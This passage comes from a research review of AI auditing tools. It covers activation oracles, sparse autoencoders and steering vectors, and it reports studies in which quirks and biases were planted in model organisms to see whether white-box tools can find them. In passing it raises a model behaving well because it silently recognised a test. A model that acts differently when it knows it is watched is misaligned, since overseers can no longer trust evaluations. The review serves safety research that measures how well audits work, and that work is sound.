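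Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without a tool, by making the edit and seeing what happens. Karvonen and colleagues chose such questions so that they would know the right answers. They consider the failure a bad sign for questions that nobody can check this way, such as whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without saying so. This inference is reasonable but not certain, because reading activations could be more useful for detecting a hidden thought than for predicting how a change of wording affects a response.

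Another defence is that these tools are meant to suggest hypotheses, not to choose between them. The DeepMind team similarly views sparse autoencoders as best for discovery. Karvonen and colleagues tested this defence on four published cases in which a natural-language autoencoder had revealed the cause of a behaviour. In one, a model gave the right answer despite a faulty calculator because it had already worked out the answer itself. The researchers described each behaviour, without its cause, to two older Claude models and asked for five guesses. In every case, the models named the right cause within their first three guesses in at least 60% of attempts.

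The tools therefore revealed little that a capable model could not have guessed. But there were only four cases, and in all of them somebody had already noticed the behaviour. The case of the model that was sceptical about AI regulation differs because the agent didn't know what it was looking for and got a subject to ask about from the autoencoder.

### Planted and natural behaviours

Activation oracles and sparse autoencoders had seemed useful in earlier auditing games, including the one that Marks and colleagues ran with human teams. Karvonen and colleagues think such tools expose planted behaviours more easily than natural ones. Intensive training on one subject can leave that subject active in a model even when it is irrelevant to the conversation, so an auditor can look for a concept that seems out of place. When the prompt causes a natural behaviour, as with randomNum, there may be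 no such concept to find.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting a quirk in a model matters. They gave small language models three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They planted each quirk using seven training methods, producing 61 models in total, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk would show it about equally often.

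White-box tools exposed the same quirk much more easily in some models than in others. The most realistic method of instilling a quirk added it to the data for one stage of the model's original training, and the tools usually had among the most difficulty exposing quirks in the resulting models. The researchers also trained 96 models to imitate the outputs of a model with a quirk. An agent using activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models and 16.3% of the time in their imitators.

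A tool's success rate therefore depends partly on how researchers made the test, even when the behaviour is equally strong. The best results in this study also generally required comparing the altered model with an unaltered one, and an auditor of a real system may not have a suitable model for comparison. But the models had only about a billion parameters, and a preference for Italian food may not leave the same traces as an intention to deceive.

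These results make it plausible that the tools did better in auditing games than in CHIVE because the behaviours in the games were planted. But the type of question could also explain the difference. In an auditing game, the auditor has to find a model's unusual behaviour, whereas in CHIVE the auditor is told the behaviour and has to find its cause. Researchers could separate the two explanations by asking CHIVE's questions about planted behaviours. If the tools still failed, the type of question would be the more likely reason.

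Planting can also make a tool look worse than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) reexamined models from both *Pando* and the quirk study and found that training had damaged many of them. Some of the *Pando* models, for example, still answered only "yes" or "no" when asked for a reason. Across 19 models with quirks, the logit lens tended to show the quirk more clearly in models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a correlation of 0.76). This is the opposite of what we would expect if more realistic models were always harder to read.

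Wang and colleagues then planted biases in medical models and had an agent audit 163 of them. All three of their white-box tools helped the agent find a bias about patients' race. For a bias about age, a steering vector lowered the agent's average score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Models with the race bias revealed more about it when they had better medical knowledge, but models with a gender bias revealed less when they had kept more of their conversational ability. A developer who tested a tool on only one of these biases could easily reach the wrong conclusion about the others.
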